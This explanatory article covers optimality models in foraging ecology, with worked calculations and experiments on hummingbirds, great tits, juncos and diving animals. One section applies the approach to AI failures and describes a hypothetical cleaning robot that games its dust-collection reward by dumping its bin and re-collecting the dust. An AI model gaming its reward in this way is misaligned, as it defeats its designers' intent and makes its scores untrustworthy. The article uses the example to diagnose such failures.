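# Optimality models in behavioral ecology as tests of adaptation, and their use in diagnosing AI failures

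## What an optimality model is and what it tests

An optimality model in behavioral ecology calculates what an animal would do if it always took the best available option, given a stated definition of "best" and stated limits on the options. Behavioral ecologists, who study how behavior contributes to survival and reproduction, compare the calculated behavior with what animals do in the laboratory or the wild. Close agreement is evidence that the researchers have understood what the behavior is for. Much of this work concerns foraging, the search for food, partly because an observer with a stopwatch can record much of the data the calculation needs. Training pushes many AI systems toward a score that engineers have specified, so a similar comparison is possible for them and may help explain why such a system fails.

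### Selection, fitness and adaptation

Individuals of a species differ, and some of their differences pass from parents to offspring. Some of these inherited differences affect how many offspring survive to breed. Natural selection is the process by which variants that leave more surviving offspring become more common over the generations. Fitness is the expected contribution of an individual or a trait to future generations, which biologists usually measure in surviving offspring. Because fitness is an expected value, luck doesn't change it. If lightning kills one of two identical hummingbirds before it can breed, the two still had the same fitness.

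An adaptation is a trait that exists because natural selection favored it for what it does. Bourrat's *Adaptations* distinguishes this long-term outcome of selection from the everyday sense of the word, as when people say that a body adapts to a hot day by sweating. A byproduct is a trait that arose as a side effect of something else and that selection did not itself favor. For example, the protein hemoglobin is an adaptation for carrying oxygen, while the redness of blood is a side effect of hemoglobin's chemistry (*Misconception Monday*, a column by the US National Center for Science Education, or NCSE). A trait's present usefulness doesn't settle which kind it is. Whale hip bones anchor some abdominal muscles, as NCSE notes, but whales have hips because their ancestors walked.

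The evolution of behavior is harder to study than the evolution of bones, because behavior leaves few fossils and nobody watched selection act on it. An optimality model is an indirect way to test whether selection shaped a behavior for a particular job. If it did, the details of the behavior should suit that job, and a researcher who has identified the job correctly should be able to predict details that nobody has measured yet.

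### The parts of a model

In a 1978 review, *Optimization Theory in Evolution*, the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith wrote that each model contains assumptions about what the animal can do and what limits it, about the quantity that selection maximizes, and, often unstated, about heredity. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, lists the animal's decision separately from the limits on it, which is clearer, but leaves heredity out. Combining the two lists gives four parts: a strategy set (the animal's options), a currency (the quantity maximized), constraints, and an assumption about heredity.

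*Optimal Foraging Theory* (Pyke, 2019) introduces the subject with a hummingbird drinking from flowers. At a fresh flower the bird gets nectar quickly. As the flower empties, nectar comes more slowly, and at some point the bird would do better to leave, although it drinks nothing while flying to the next flower. The problem is how long the bird should stay at each flower.

The strategy set is the range of behaviors compared in the model to find the best one. Here it is the time the bird might spend at each flower, limited to one, two, three or four seconds to keep the arithmetic short. The model can't identify a behavior as best if the modeler left it out of the set. If the bird could also drain a flower faster by piercing its base, a model containing only staying times would leave out that option.

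The currency is the measurable quantity that the model uses as a stand-in for fitness. Modelers need one because it is hard to measure directly how a behavior affects the number of surviving offspring. Pyke observes that it is hard even to imagine an experiment that varies how long animals stay at their food and then measures the consequences for fitness. The most common currency is the net rate of energy intake, which is energy gained minus energy spent, per unit of time. This is reasonable for a bird drinking nectar, since nectar provides little besides energy, at least if the bird is doing nothing else at the time and no predator is nearby. It is much less suitable for an animal whose foods differ in nutrients or contain toxins. An animal that has to survive a winter night without eating may also benefit more from making a shortfall unlikely than from a high average intake. The right currency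 is then the probability of getting enough energy.

Constraints are the limits that the model takes as fixed. For the hummingbird, they include the flight time between flowers, the schedule on which a flower yields its nectar, and what the bird knows. The standard models that Stephens sets out, one for choosing food items and one for leaving patches of food, both assume that the forager already knows how rich and how common everything is. King and Marshall, in *Optimal foraging*, call perfect knowledge clearly unrealistic, though they think the theory needed the assumption to get started. Their examples of constraints include speed, mouth size and memory.

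With invented numbers, and ignoring the energy the bird burns, the calculation looks like this:

| Seconds at each flower | Energy taken per flower | Energy per second, flowers 2 seconds apart | Energy per second, flowers 8 seconds apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 7 | 1.75 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.80 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 0.83 |

Each rate is the energy from one flower divided by the total time spent at the flower and flying to the next. When the flight takes two seconds, the best stay is three seconds, and when it takes eight seconds, the best stay is four. A different currency can give a different answer. If the bird were maximizing energy per flower instead, it should stay four seconds however long the flight.

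Finally, selection can bring hummingbirds to the three-second stay only if differences in staying time are at least partly inherited, and if birds with the best staying time tend to have offspring that share it. Foraging models usually take this for granted and treat offspring as copies of their parents. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* describes how interactions between genes can stop the best available form of a trait from spreading through a whole population. Defenders of the method reply that new mutations remove such obstacles in the long run. That requires the right mutations to appear while the environment stays much the same, and how often this happens in nature is an empirical question that modeling cannot answer.

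### Where the method came from

Engineers and economists solved problems of this form long before ecologists did. An engineer looks for the lightest beam that will carry a given load, and an economist works out which purchases would give a shopper the most satisfaction on a fixed budget. In ecology the approach dates from 1966, when *The American Naturalist* published papers by J. M. Emlen and by Robert MacArthur and Eric Pianka back to back. The papers differed in detail, but Schoener, in *A Brief History of Optimal Foraging Ecology*, credits them jointly with the new proposal that evolution has given animals a tendency to maximize net energy gained per unit of feeding time, and that this tendency explains why they take some prey and pass over others.

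In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a series in which scientists recalled writing much-cited papers, Pianka (1988) describes how he and MacArthur developed their 1966 foraging model. MacArthur had just moved to Princeton and had almost no colleagues there to talk to when Pianka arrived as a postdoctoral researcher. Over the fall and winter of 1965–66, they worked through MacArthur's ideas about the costs and benefits of foraging. Pianka describes ecology and economics as full of analogous phenomena, and the model, like an economic one, sets costs against profits. One result was that an animal should eat a broad diet when food is scarce and a narrow one when food is plentiful, because passing up a poor item is worthwhile only if something better is likely to come along soon.

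The method changed when ecologists borrowed it from engineering. An engineer decides what a beam is for, but an ecologist has to guess what selection favored, and that guess is part of what needs testing.

In *Optimal foraging*, Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov (1977) reviewed the existing work and sorted most of it into four problems a forager faces: which types of food to eat, which type of patch to feed in, how to divide its time among patches, and how fast and in what pattern to move. They concluded that the available data supported the simple models reasonably well, but expected the models to need a lot of modification, particularly where energy alone was too simple a currency. That conclusion merits some caution, because Pyke (1984) wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* that the review had taken a "proselytizing stance" and that it was still too early to judge how useful the approach was.

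### What a test examines

Suppose somebody times real hummingbirds where the flowers are two seconds apart, and the birds stay four seconds instead of the predicted three. Maynard Smith argued in 1978 that a mismatch like this counts against the model's particular set of hypotheses about currency, constraints and heredity. It doesn't show that the birds forage suboptimally, because the test doesn't examine the general idea that nature optimizes. The researcher assumes that idea in order to derive, from the specific hypotheses, a prediction that observation can contradict.

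The same rule applies when a prediction succeeds. If the birds stayed exactly three seconds, that would support the claim that selection favored energy per second in this behavior, under these limits. It would not show that selection produces the best possible animals. Similarly, Stephens dislikes the name "optimal foraging" because people easily mistake it for a claim about the single best way to forage.

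When a prediction fails, the researcher looks for the faulty hypothesis. The currency may be wrong, and the birds get as much as they can from each flower. Or a constraint may be wrong, and flight is so dangerous or tiring that a two-second trip should count as eight seconds. Either change brings the prediction to four seconds, so the researcher needs a new observation to tell them apart. If the researcher moves the flowers much closer together, birds that stay long because flying is dangerous or tiring should start leaving earlier, while birds that drain every flower should stay as long as before. Without this second test, a revision only redescribes what the researcher already knew. Richard Lewontin, an evolutionary geneticist, objected more broadly that anyone free to revise in this way can protect the belief in adaptation from any result.

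A successful test supports a model more strongly when the prediction was more demanding. A qualitative test checks whether behavior changes in the predicted direction, for example whether hummingbirds stay longer at each flower when the flowers are farther apart. A quantitative test checks whether behavior matches the predicted number within sampling error. If the model predicts a stay of three seconds, it passes if the observed average is 3.2 seconds with a margin of error of 0.3. It fails if the average is 4.0 seconds with the same margin, even if the birds do stay longer when the flowers are farther apart.

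Qualitative tests are easier to run than quantitative ones, but too many explanations pass them. Stephens points out that any model in which animals somehow value more food in less time would fit the broad trends in the foraging data, whether or not the animals maximize a rate. A rival explanation may not involve foraging efficiency at all. A hummingbird that has to catch its breath after a long flight will also stay longer at flowers that are far apart, as a byproduct of fatigue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats qualitative agreement as not enough to show that a trait is locally optimal, meaning better than any alternative that would not require a redesigned organism. Showing that requires a quantitative match and a check on whether individuals differ in how well they fit the model.

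### The same question about AI systems

In machine learning, reward is the score that training assigns to an AI system's behavior and adjusts the system to increase. It might be points in a game, or a grade that a person or another program gives to each of a chatbot's answers. The training environment is the set of situations in which the system earns reward, together with any flaws in the scoring. Training produces a policy, which is the mapping from situations to actions that the system follows.

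When a trained system does something its designers did not want, there are two broad explanations, malfunction and misalignment. A malfunction serves no goal and happens because the system lacks the skill, information or working parts to do better. Misalignment means that the system's behavior is directed at something other than what the designers intended, and misaligned optimization is the case where the system pursues that other thing effectively. Making a system more capable tends to fix a malfunction but may make misaligned optimization worse.

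Suppose a cleaning robot was trained with a reward for the weight of dust it sucked up per hour, and its owner finds that it keeps emptying its bin onto the carpet. The latch on the bin may be loose, but the reward also favors dumping, because in a clean room the robot can earn more by dumping its dust and collecting it again than by searching for the little that remains. An optimality model makes this explanation testable. If the reward explains the dumping, the robot should dump more often as the room gets cleaner, whereas a loose latch would open about as often in a dirty room as in a clean one. The model should also give a figure for how clean the room must be before dumping earns more reward than searching.

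Here the investigator has an advantage over the ecologist and doesn't have to guess the reward, because it is on record. It is harder to tell whether a failure that the training reward favored shows misaligned optimization. The robot may have acquired the goal of collecting dust and be pursuing it by whatever means work, or training may have given it a fixed routine, triggered by a clean floor, that happened to score well. It would dump dust in the same rooms at the same rate either way, so its owner could not tell which was true until something changed, such as getting a new bin that opens differently.

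## Deriving what a forager should do

The hummingbird table compares only four staying times. Algebra covers every possible staying time at once and shows which features of the habitat affect the answer. Much of foraging theory grew out of two such calculations. The prey model identifies which food items a forager should accept when it meets them one at a time. The patch model identifies how long it should stay in a patch of food that it is using up. Both models use the long-term average rate of energy intake as their currency.

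### Which items to accept

An animal that eats everything it finds may do worse than one that skips some food, because eating takes time. Let e be the net energy an item provides, in joules (J), and h its handling time, the seconds the animal needs to catch, prepare and swallow it. The ratio e/h is the item's profitability.

A hypothetical forager can eat two types of prey. The better type yields e₁ = 10 J for h₁ = 5 s of handling, or 2 J per second. The poorer type yields e₂ = 4 J for h₂ = 8 s, or 0.5 J per second. For each second it spends searching, the forager meets on average λ₁ items of the better type and λ₂ of the poorer type.

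If it eats only the better type, one second of searching brings λ₁e₁ joules and leads to λ₁h₁ seconds of handling. Its intake rate is therefore

R = λ₁e₁ / (1 + λ₁h₁)

If it eats both types, the rate becomes

R₁₂ = (λ₁e₁ + λ₂e₂) / (1 + λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂)

Adding the poorer type pays only if R₁₂ is greater than R. Multiplying out that inequality and cancelling leaves a short condition:

e₂/h₂ > R

The forager should eat a poorer item only if doing so brings in energy faster than ignoring it and looking for better food. When the forager meets a better item every 10 seconds (λ₁ = 0.1), its average intake without the poorer type, R, is 0.67 J per second. A poorer item contains 4 J and takes eight seconds to eat. The forager could expect to gain 5.3 J elsewhere in that time, so it should move on. When better items turn up half as often (λ₁ = 0.05), R falls to 0.4 J per second. The forager could then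 expect only 3.2 J elsewhere in eight seconds, so it should eat the poorer item. The best choice changes when R is 0.5 J per second, which corresponds to meeting one better item every 15 seconds.

The poorer type's own encounter rate, λ₂, cancels out of the condition, which is the model's least obvious result. However common the poorer type is, its abundance doesn't affect whether the forager should eat it:

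| Search time per better item | J per second, better type only | J per second, also eating a poorer type met every 10 s | J per second, also eating a poorer type met every 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 15 s | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 s | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

With more than two types, the modeler ranks them by profitability and adds them to the diet in that order, stopping before the first type whose profitability is below the rate the diet already provides. The model also predicts that the forager will accept each type either always or never, because if accepting a type some of the time raises the average, accepting it every time raises it most.

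Green (1989), in *Putting Ecology Back into Optimal Foraging Theory*, lists what the derivation assumes:

- The forager can't search while it is handling an item.
- It meets items one at a time and at random, so one meeting gives no hint of when the next will come.
- Each type has a fixed energy value, handling time and encounter rate, which the forager's choices don't alter.
- The forager recognizes each type instantly, without error and at no cost.
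- It knows all these values from the start and makes no use of anything it learns along the way.

Even when a model correctly predicts an animal's behavior, the reason for that behavior remains open. In *Optimal foraging: Attack strategy of a mantid* (1976), Eric Charnov found that a mantid behaved as his model of this kind predicted, but cautioned that energetic efficiency might be only one of several factors behind its behavior.

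### How long to stay

Charnov published the patch model in the same year. Let g(t) be the energy a forager has taken from a patch after t seconds, and let τ be the travel time to the next patch. Its average rate over the whole cycle is

R(t) = g(t) / (t + τ)

Whether another second in the patch raises this average depends on how that second compares with it, just as a student's next exam raises their average only if the mark is above it. The forager should stay while its current rate of gain, g′(t), is higher than the average, and leave when the two are equal. Setting the derivative of R(t) to zero gives the same condition:

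g′(t) = g(t) / (t + τ)

This is the marginal value theorem, after the economists' term for the value of one more unit of something.

To get a number out of it, the modeler needs a formula for the gain. A common choice is g(t) = Gt/(t + b), where G is all the energy in the patch and b is the time the forager takes to collect half of it. Putting this into the condition and simplifying gives t² = bτ, so the best stay is the square root of bτ. With b = 9 s and G = 100 J:

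| Travel time | Best stay | Energy taken per patch | Average rate, and current rate on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 6 s | 40 J | 4.0 J per second |
| 16 s | 12 s | 57 J | 2.0 J per second |
| 36 s | 18 s | 67 J | 1.2 J per second |

A ninefold increase in travel time only triples the time the forager stays in a patch. The forager always leaves food behind, and it leaves more food when other patches are close.

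G doesn't appear in the formula for the best stay. If every patch held twice as much energy and b stayed the same, the forager would gain twice as much and leave at the same moment. *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* (Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues, 2013) proves that, for any gain curve, multiplying the gains by a constant doesn't change the best stay, as long as all the patches are alike and travel time is unchanged. But if b fell from 9 to 4 seconds, the best stay for a 16-second trip would drop from 12 seconds to 8. Pyke predicts more simply that foragers should spend less time per patch in better habitats, which is right when b falls but wrong when only G rises.

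Where patches differ, the forager should leave every patch it uses at the same current rate of gain, which is the average rate for the habitat. In a habitat with equal numbers of 50 J and 200 J patches, all with b = 9 s and 26.5 seconds of travel between patches, the best achievable average is 2 J per second. The forager's current rate falls to that level after 6 seconds in a poor patch and 21 seconds in a rich one, so here it should stay longer where there is more food.

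The patch model's assumptions resemble the prey model's. Traveling and feeding are separate activities, the forager meets patches at random, and it knows how good each type is. The gain curve also has to flatten eventually, or the forager would have no reason to leave.

The model also assumes that the forager learns nothing from what it catches in a patch, which Green regards as a serious weakness. A bird that catches whole insects gains energy in jumps, and its current rate between catches is zero, so it can't simply watch its rate decline. The best practical rule depends on how the prey are distributed. If every patch starts with the same number of insects, the bird should leave after a fixed number of catches. If most insects are in a few patches, each catch is evidence that the bird is in a good one, and leaving after a long enough run of bad luck works better. In one such uneven case,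 Green calculated that a forager using its experience averaged 8.07 prey per unit of time, while one that ignored it averaged 4.60.

### Robust and fragile predictions

Real animals violate many of these assumptions, so a prediction is more useful if the researcher knows how much it depends on each one. The prediction that longer travel leads to longer stays holds under most changes to the assumptions. Stephens credits the mathematical biologist John McNamara with a persuasive argument, published in 1982, that any rate-maximizing model would predict it. Longer travel lowers the average rate of gain in the habitat, so the forager gains less by leaving. Calcagno and colleagues prove the result for habitats with several types of patch and for animals that burn energy while traveling, two cases that the usual graphical argument doesn't cover. The result also holds in a model by the ecologist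 Allan Oaten, described by Green, in which the forager learns about a patch from its catches, but the prediction that a forager leaves every patch at the same rate of gain generally fails there.

All-or-nothing acceptance is a much less robust prediction. Stephens showed in 1985 that it disappears as soon as the model allows any variation in the forager's choices. Suppose the forager in the worked example meets better prey every 14 seconds on average, so it should refuse every poorer item. If it misjudges that interval as 16 seconds on some days, it will accept them on those days, and an observer who pools data across days will see it taking the poorer type part of the time. Selection against such errors may also be weak. With a poorer item every 10 seconds, accepting all of them would lower intake from 0.526 to 0.517 J per second, a loss of less than 2%.

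The claim that a type's own abundance doesn't matter depends on perfect recognition. If a bird can't tell an edible insect from a distasteful one that looks the same, it has to accept or refuse them as a single type. When the edible insects become more common, the average value of that type rises, which can bring it into the diet.

Even the preference for the more profitable item depends on the forager meeting items one at a time. If it meets two at once and can take only one, it should choose the one with the larger value of e − Rh, the energy gained from the item minus the energy it could expect to gain elsewhere during the handling time. If R is 0.4 J per second, this value is 10 J for an item with 14 J and a handling time of 10 seconds, and 8 J for one with 10 J and 5 seconds. The forager should therefore take the first item, although its profitability is lower (1.4 against 2 J per second).

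Like other qualitative results, a longer stay after longer travel is therefore weak evidence about which currency is right. Accepting poorer prey 30% of the time contradicts the simplest prey model, but a rate maximizer with imperfect judgment would also accept it some of the time. Experimenters would learn more by checking where acceptance changes from rare to common, and whether that point stays at 15 seconds when they make the poorer prey ten times as abundant.

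### Avoiding a shortfall

Both models use only averages. An animal might choose between a dish that always holds two worms and one that holds either none or four, with equal probability. Both dishes average two worms, so an animal that maximized its long-term rate would have no preference.

The answer changes for an animal that has to get through the night without eating and so minimizes its probability of a shortfall. With one choice left, the variable dish gives it an even chance of survival whether it needs two worms or three. The constant dish guarantees survival if it needs two and death if it needs three. This leads to the energy budget rule, which predicts that an animal should avoid variability when its expected intake covers its needs and seek variability when it doesn't.

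A forager's total intake over a day depends on many separate finds. In *Optimal foraging: Some simple stochastic models* (1982), Stephens and Charnov showed that when a forager meets food at random, the distribution of this total approaches a bell curve, so its mean and standard deviation determine the risk of a shortfall. Suppose one feeding site yields an average of 110 J a day with a standard deviation of 10 J, and another yields 105 J with a standard deviation of 2.5 J. An animal that needs 100 J has a 16% chance of falling short at the first site and a 2% chance at the second, so it should choose the second. If it needs 115 J, the chances are 69% and almost 100%, so it should choose the first. A rate maximizer would choose the first site in both cases because its average is higher.

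In other cases the two currencies predict much the same behavior. Stephens and Charnov worked through an example which suggested that the mean and variance of natural food supplies may be related in a way that makes the predictions similar. To tell the currencies apart, a researcher therefore has to find or create conditions where they predict different behavior.

Banerjee and Thaker (2025), in *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, used the two-worm choice described above. Lizards that fed daily chose the constant dish an average of 9.9 times and the variable dish 7.3 times. Lizards that went 48 hours without food between test days chose the variable dish an average of 10 times and the constant dish 7.5 times. These preferences fit the rule in direction, as did those of the yellow-eyed juncos that first drew attention to the effect. But the lizards' preferences were mild, and Banerjee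 and Thaker didn't measure whether the hungry lizards were heading for a shortfall.

Other studies have found starving animals that still avoid variability, or animals that show no preference. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025), rats spent less time in variable patches than in standard ones when travel was short, and equal time in both when it was long. They tolerated risk more in the poorer environment but did not come to prefer it. Some of the disagreement may come from applying the rule too crudely. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes a revision of the rule by Lim and colleagues, in which animals with very low or very high energy budgets should again be indifferent to risk. This makes sense if the animal's chance of survival is about the same whichever option it takes.

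### When the best choice depends on the animal's condition

When an animal has several choices left to make before nightfall, the best choice at each point depends on how much it has already eaten and how much time remains. Modelers call the animal's current condition, usually its energy reserves, its state. They find the best choice for every state and time by dynamic programming, which works backward from the last choice. They first find the best final choice for every possible state. For the choice before it, they consider each state the animal might end up in and use the results for the final choice to calculate its chance of survival from there.

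With two visits to the worm dishes left, an animal that needs four worms should choose the constant dish twice, and it will survive. An animal that needs seven must choose the variable dish twice, and it has a one in four chance of surviving. If it needs six, it should visit each dish once, in either order, which gives it a one in two chance. If it visits the variable dish first and wins, it should then switch to the constant dish. The animal goes from seeking risk to avoiding it, although it is minimizing its probability of starving in both choices.

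Danger from predators fits into the same framework. *Fatness and fitness* (2016) models an animal that rests or forages at each step. Foraging brings a better chance of food but a higher risk of attack, and the animal starves if its reserves reach zero. The best policy minimizes total deaths from starvation and predation, so the modeler doesn't have to decide separately how many joules a given amount of danger is worth.

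In *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, Nonacs (2001) used dynamic programming to check how far Charnov's result holds for such an animal. Each simulated patch had 20 hiding places and began with 4, 8 or 12 prey. Some patches also hid a predator, and the longer the forager went without meeting one, the less likely it was that the patch had one. The risk of meeting a predator fell from 10% in the first time step to less than 2% by the tenth. A forager that moved to a new patch had a 5% risk of dying on the way and then faced the initial 10% risk again.

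Under these conditions the best strategy was consistently to stay longer than the marginal value theorem predicts. In the studies Nonacs reviewed, most real animals had missed the theorem's quantitative predictions in the same direction. Some of the theorem's qualitative predictions also failed, including those about how much food a forager should leave behind and how travel costs should affect it.

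The extra realism makes the models harder to test because a researcher has to know how the predators hunt, what else the animal is doing while it feeds, and how hungry it is likely to be. The researcher should measure these factors separately instead of adjusting their values until the model fits.

### Diving animals

A change in constraints can reverse a prediction even when the currency stays the same. Seabirds and seals feed under water and surface to breathe, and biologists have often applied the marginal value theorem to them by treating a dive as a visit to a patch. Houston, Fayet and McNamara (2025), in *Optimal diving*, show why this can be a mistake. A diver takes up oxygen more slowly as its stores fill, so each extra second under water requires more extra time at the surface than the one before.

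Let s be the surface time and s′ the extra surface time that one more second under water requires. A complete cycle lasts t + τ + s, where τ is now the time spent swimming down and back. The diver should stop feeding when

g′(t) / (1 + s′) = R

One more second of feeding adds s′ seconds at the surface, so the condition divides the gain from that second by the total time added, 1 + s′. If surface time didn't depend on the length of the dive, s′ would be zero and the condition would be Charnov's.

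Houston and colleagues illustrate the condition with a surface-time formula from a study of a deep-diving bird. If the bird gains a constant 0.3 units of energy per second of feeding and needs 50 seconds to swim down and back, the formula gives a best feeding time of about 100 seconds, with 55 seconds at the surface. At that point, each extra second of feeding adds about two seconds to the total time, so the effective rate of gain falls to the bird's average of 0.15 units per second. The marginal value theorem gives no leaving time here, because the rate of gain while feeding never falls. Because extra feeding also requires extra surface time, a diver may do best to leave while its intake is still rising. Adélie penguins did so in 20% of dives in an earlier study that Houston and colleagues cite. Their analysis shows that such dives can be optimal, but not that the penguins left at the best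 moment.

Even the prediction that longer travel means a longer stay can fail for a diver. With the same formula and a constant rate of gain, the best feeding time rises from 82 seconds to 100 as travel time goes from 10 seconds to 50, then falls to 94 seconds when travel takes 100 seconds and to 72 when it takes 200. On long trips the swim uses so much oxygen that each second of feeding adds a lot of time at the surface. The diver is still maximizing its rate of energy gain, so the claim that Stephens attributed to McNamara, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, is too broad for animals with this constraint. In one study, Antarctic fur seals did show a rise and then a fall, although the researchers had expected feeding time simply to increase with depth.

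Houston and colleagues also prove that if the rate of gain rises with depth to a peak and then declines, the best depth is always shallower than the peak. A diver that feeds slightly above the peak gets almost as much food and spends less time swimming and at the surface. In the field studies they cite, evidence from Weddell seals at one site gave some support to the prediction, while evidence from Antarctic fur seals contradicted it. Neither study measured energy gain conclusively, though, and the fur seals' prey may differ in energy content or be easier to catch at some depths. If the prediction is right, biologists who use divers' feeding rates to estimate prey abundance could underestimate it, since the richest water may lie below the best depth for feeding.

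## Laboratory experiments in which the payoffs are set

In the wild, a researcher has to estimate how often an animal meets each kind of food and how long it spends traveling. In a laboratory the researcher can choose these values, calculate the best behavior for them, and then change one value at a time to see how the animal responds.

### Great tits at a conveyor belt

The prey model predicts that a forager ignores the abundance of poorer prey. Testing this requires separate control over how often the forager meets each type of prey. Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977, *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)*) got that control by presenting prey on a conveyor belt to five captive great tits, a common European songbird. Krebs later told Sridhar (2017, *Revisiting Krebs et al. 1977*) that he had caught four of the birds in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, and raised the fifth by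 hand, and that Erichsen had designed the belt for another purpose.

The belt carried profitable and unprofitable pieces of mealworm past the bird. One observer restocked the belt while another watched the bird on a video monitor. Because the belt kept moving, a bird that stopped to eat an unprofitable piece could miss a profitable one.

When both types of prey came rarely, the birds took them without preference. When the profitable type came more often, the birds let the poorer type pass, whether it was rare or common. Simple habit would not explain this, because a bird that ate whatever it saw most often would have eaten more of the poorer prey when the researchers put more of it on the belt.

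The model predicts that the birds will switch from taking everything to taking only the better prey in a single step, but their switch was not that abrupt. Krebs and colleagues suggested that the birds were sampling, spending some time on poorer pieces to keep track of what was available and how good it was. Mistakes could produce the same behavior, and the researchers wrote that nobody could tell the two apart without a specific model of sampling. Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time*, added runs of bad luck, slow learning and incomplete adaptation as possible causes. They argued that without further tests nobody could know which explanation was right, or whether the birds were maximizing their intake at all.

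These explanations make different predictions. If the birds are sampling, they should take more poor pieces just after conditions change and fewer once conditions have been stable for a while. If they are confusing the two types, they should take fewer poor pieces when the experimenter makes the types easier to tell apart.

Another difficulty is that the prey model assumes prey arrive in random order. If the items on a belt follow a pattern, a bird may learn that a good piece is about to arrive and let a poor one go for that reason. Krebs told Sridhar that Rechten and colleagues had corrected the theory in 1981 to allow for prey that did not arrive at random.

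Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003), in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, instead removed the pattern by repeating the belt experiment with two types of mealworm in random order. They used four encounter rates, some below and some above the critical value at which the model predicts that a bird should stop taking the poorer type.

The birds ate the better type in 95% of cases when they met it. When better prey was scarcer than the critical value, the model predicts that a bird should also take every poorer item, and in 77% of cases the birds' behavior did not differ significantly from that. When better prey was more common, the birds should have taken no poorer items, but no bird ever stopped taking them completely. In 67% of cases they took significantly fewer than all of the poorer items, and in the other third Berec and colleagues could not statistically distinguish their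 behavior from taking every one.

The experiment therefore supports the predicted direction of change but contradicts the prediction of complete refusal. The 77% figure is also weaker support than it may seem, because if a bird meets only a few poor items and refuses one, a statistical test may not distinguish it from a bird that always accepts them.

A forager with imperfect recognition should make most of its errors on the poorer prey. In the worked example for the prey model, with a better item every 10 seconds, the forager loses 1.3 J if it mistakenly eats a poorer item instead of searching on, and 6.7 J if it mistakenly refuses a better one. A bird that is unsure of an item's type should therefore usually eat it, so it would accept nearly all good prey and often accept poor prey too. Berec and colleagues saw roughly this pattern, although they did not test whether their birds confused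 the types.

### Cowie's patches and the missing costs

In 1977 R. J. Cowie tested the patch model on great tits in an aviary. He hid pieces of mealworm in cups of sawdust on artificial trees, so each cup was a patch that became poorer as the bird searched it. He lengthened the time between patches by covering the cups with lids that were harder to remove.

The birds stayed longer in each cup than Cowie had predicted. His prediction had counted the food they gained but not the energy they used. He then recalculated how long the birds should stay, taking into account that a bird uses more energy traveling than searching in a patch. Their behavior did not differ significantly from the new prediction.

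The effect of the correction is easy to derive. A bird burns some energy whether it is traveling or searching, and this shared cost doesn't affect the best time to leave. Only the extra cost of traveling does. If each second of travel costs c joules more than a second of searching, the bird should choose the stay t that maximizes

(g(t) − cτ) / (t + τ)

where g(t) is again the energy gained in the patch and τ the travel time. A more costly trip lengthens the best stay, just as a longer one does.

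The table uses the invented patch from the earlier examples, which holds 100 J and takes 9 seconds to half empty. It compares the cost explanation with a rival in which travel has no extra cost and the bird is simply 3.5 seconds slow to leave:

| Travel time | Best stay, no extra cost | Best stay, travel costs an extra 1 J per second | No extra cost, but the bird leaves 3.5 s late |
|---|---|---|---|
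| 4 s | 6.0 s | 6.8 s | 9.5 s |
| 16 s | 12.0 s | 15.5 s | 15.5 s |
| 36 s | 18.0 s | 29.1 s | 21.5 s |

A researcher who had tested only 16-second trips and seen stays of 15.5 seconds could not tell which explanation was right. An extra loss of 1 J per second would fit the data, but that would be weak evidence, because a researcher free to choose the size of the loss can fit almost any overlong stay. An extra loss of 0.5 J per second gives a best stay of 13.6 seconds, and an extra loss of 2 J per second gives 20.6 seconds.

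Pierce and Ollason objected that Cowie should have measured the costs of traveling and searching by experiment. Instead, they argued, he accepted a fit that depended on an unverified assumption and concluded that the birds foraged optimally. They also observed that researchers who look for agreement with a model are more likely to find it when their data are poor, because a small or noisy sample may show no significant difference from a wrong prediction.

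In Cowie's defense, flying does take more energy than searching a cup, and the same correction had to fit the lengths of stays at more than one travel time. In a reply printed with the critique, Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel rejected most of Pierce and Ollason's case but agreed with some of the points near the end of their list, where the complaint about Cowie appears.

Cowie could have answered the objection by measuring how much oxygen the birds used while traveling and while searching, converting this to energy, and calculating the best length of stay before timing any birds. A better test would have changed the energy needed for travel without changing its duration, for example by fitting the birds with small weights. A heavier load should have lengthened the stays by an amount Cowie could calculate in advance if energy use explained them, but made no difference if the birds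 were just slow to leave.

### Variable food and delayed food

Cowie kept energy per unit of time as the currency and changed only how he calculated it. In 1980, Thomas Caraco and colleagues tested the currency itself. They gave yellow-eyed juncos, a kind of American sparrow, a choice between a constant amount of food and a variable amount with the same average. A bird that maximized energy per unit of time would have no preference between the two.

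The experimenters also controlled the birds' energy budgets, as Stephens describes. Juncos that received food fast enough to maintain the weight they would reach with unlimited food preferred the constant option, while those that received it too slowly to maintain that weight preferred the variable one.

The energy budget rule predicts this pattern, and the result is stronger evidence than the lizards' choices because the researchers knew the birds' budgets. It also makes some simpler explanations unlikely. A general liking for variable food would not reverse with the feeding rate, and if hunger only made the birds careless, they should have chosen at random. But the switch may not occur in all species. Stephens mentions early evidence that bananaquits, small tropical nectar-feeding birds, do not show it.

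Animals also care how soon food arrives, often more than a rate maximizer should. Stephens gives the example of a forager that chooses every two minutes between 1 J after 30 seconds and 10 J after a minute. The next choice comes at the same time either way, so the larger reward yields ten times as much energy over the long run. In experiments with this structure, rats and pigeons have often chosen the smaller, earlier reward even though waiting would have brought them more food.

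Stephens thinks the most convincing explanation is that animals expect interruptions. A predator or a rival may drive the animal away before the larger reward arrives. But if the larger reward is twice the size and comes 30 seconds later, choosing the smaller one makes sense only if the animal has at least a 50% chance of losing the food in those 30 seconds. For a reward ten times the size, the chance would have to be at least 90%.

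None of the experiments included interruptions. Any expectation of being interrupted would have to be inborn or come from outside the experiment, although animals do respond in other ways to the presence of potential interrupters. Stephens therefore doubts that interruptions explain the whole effect.

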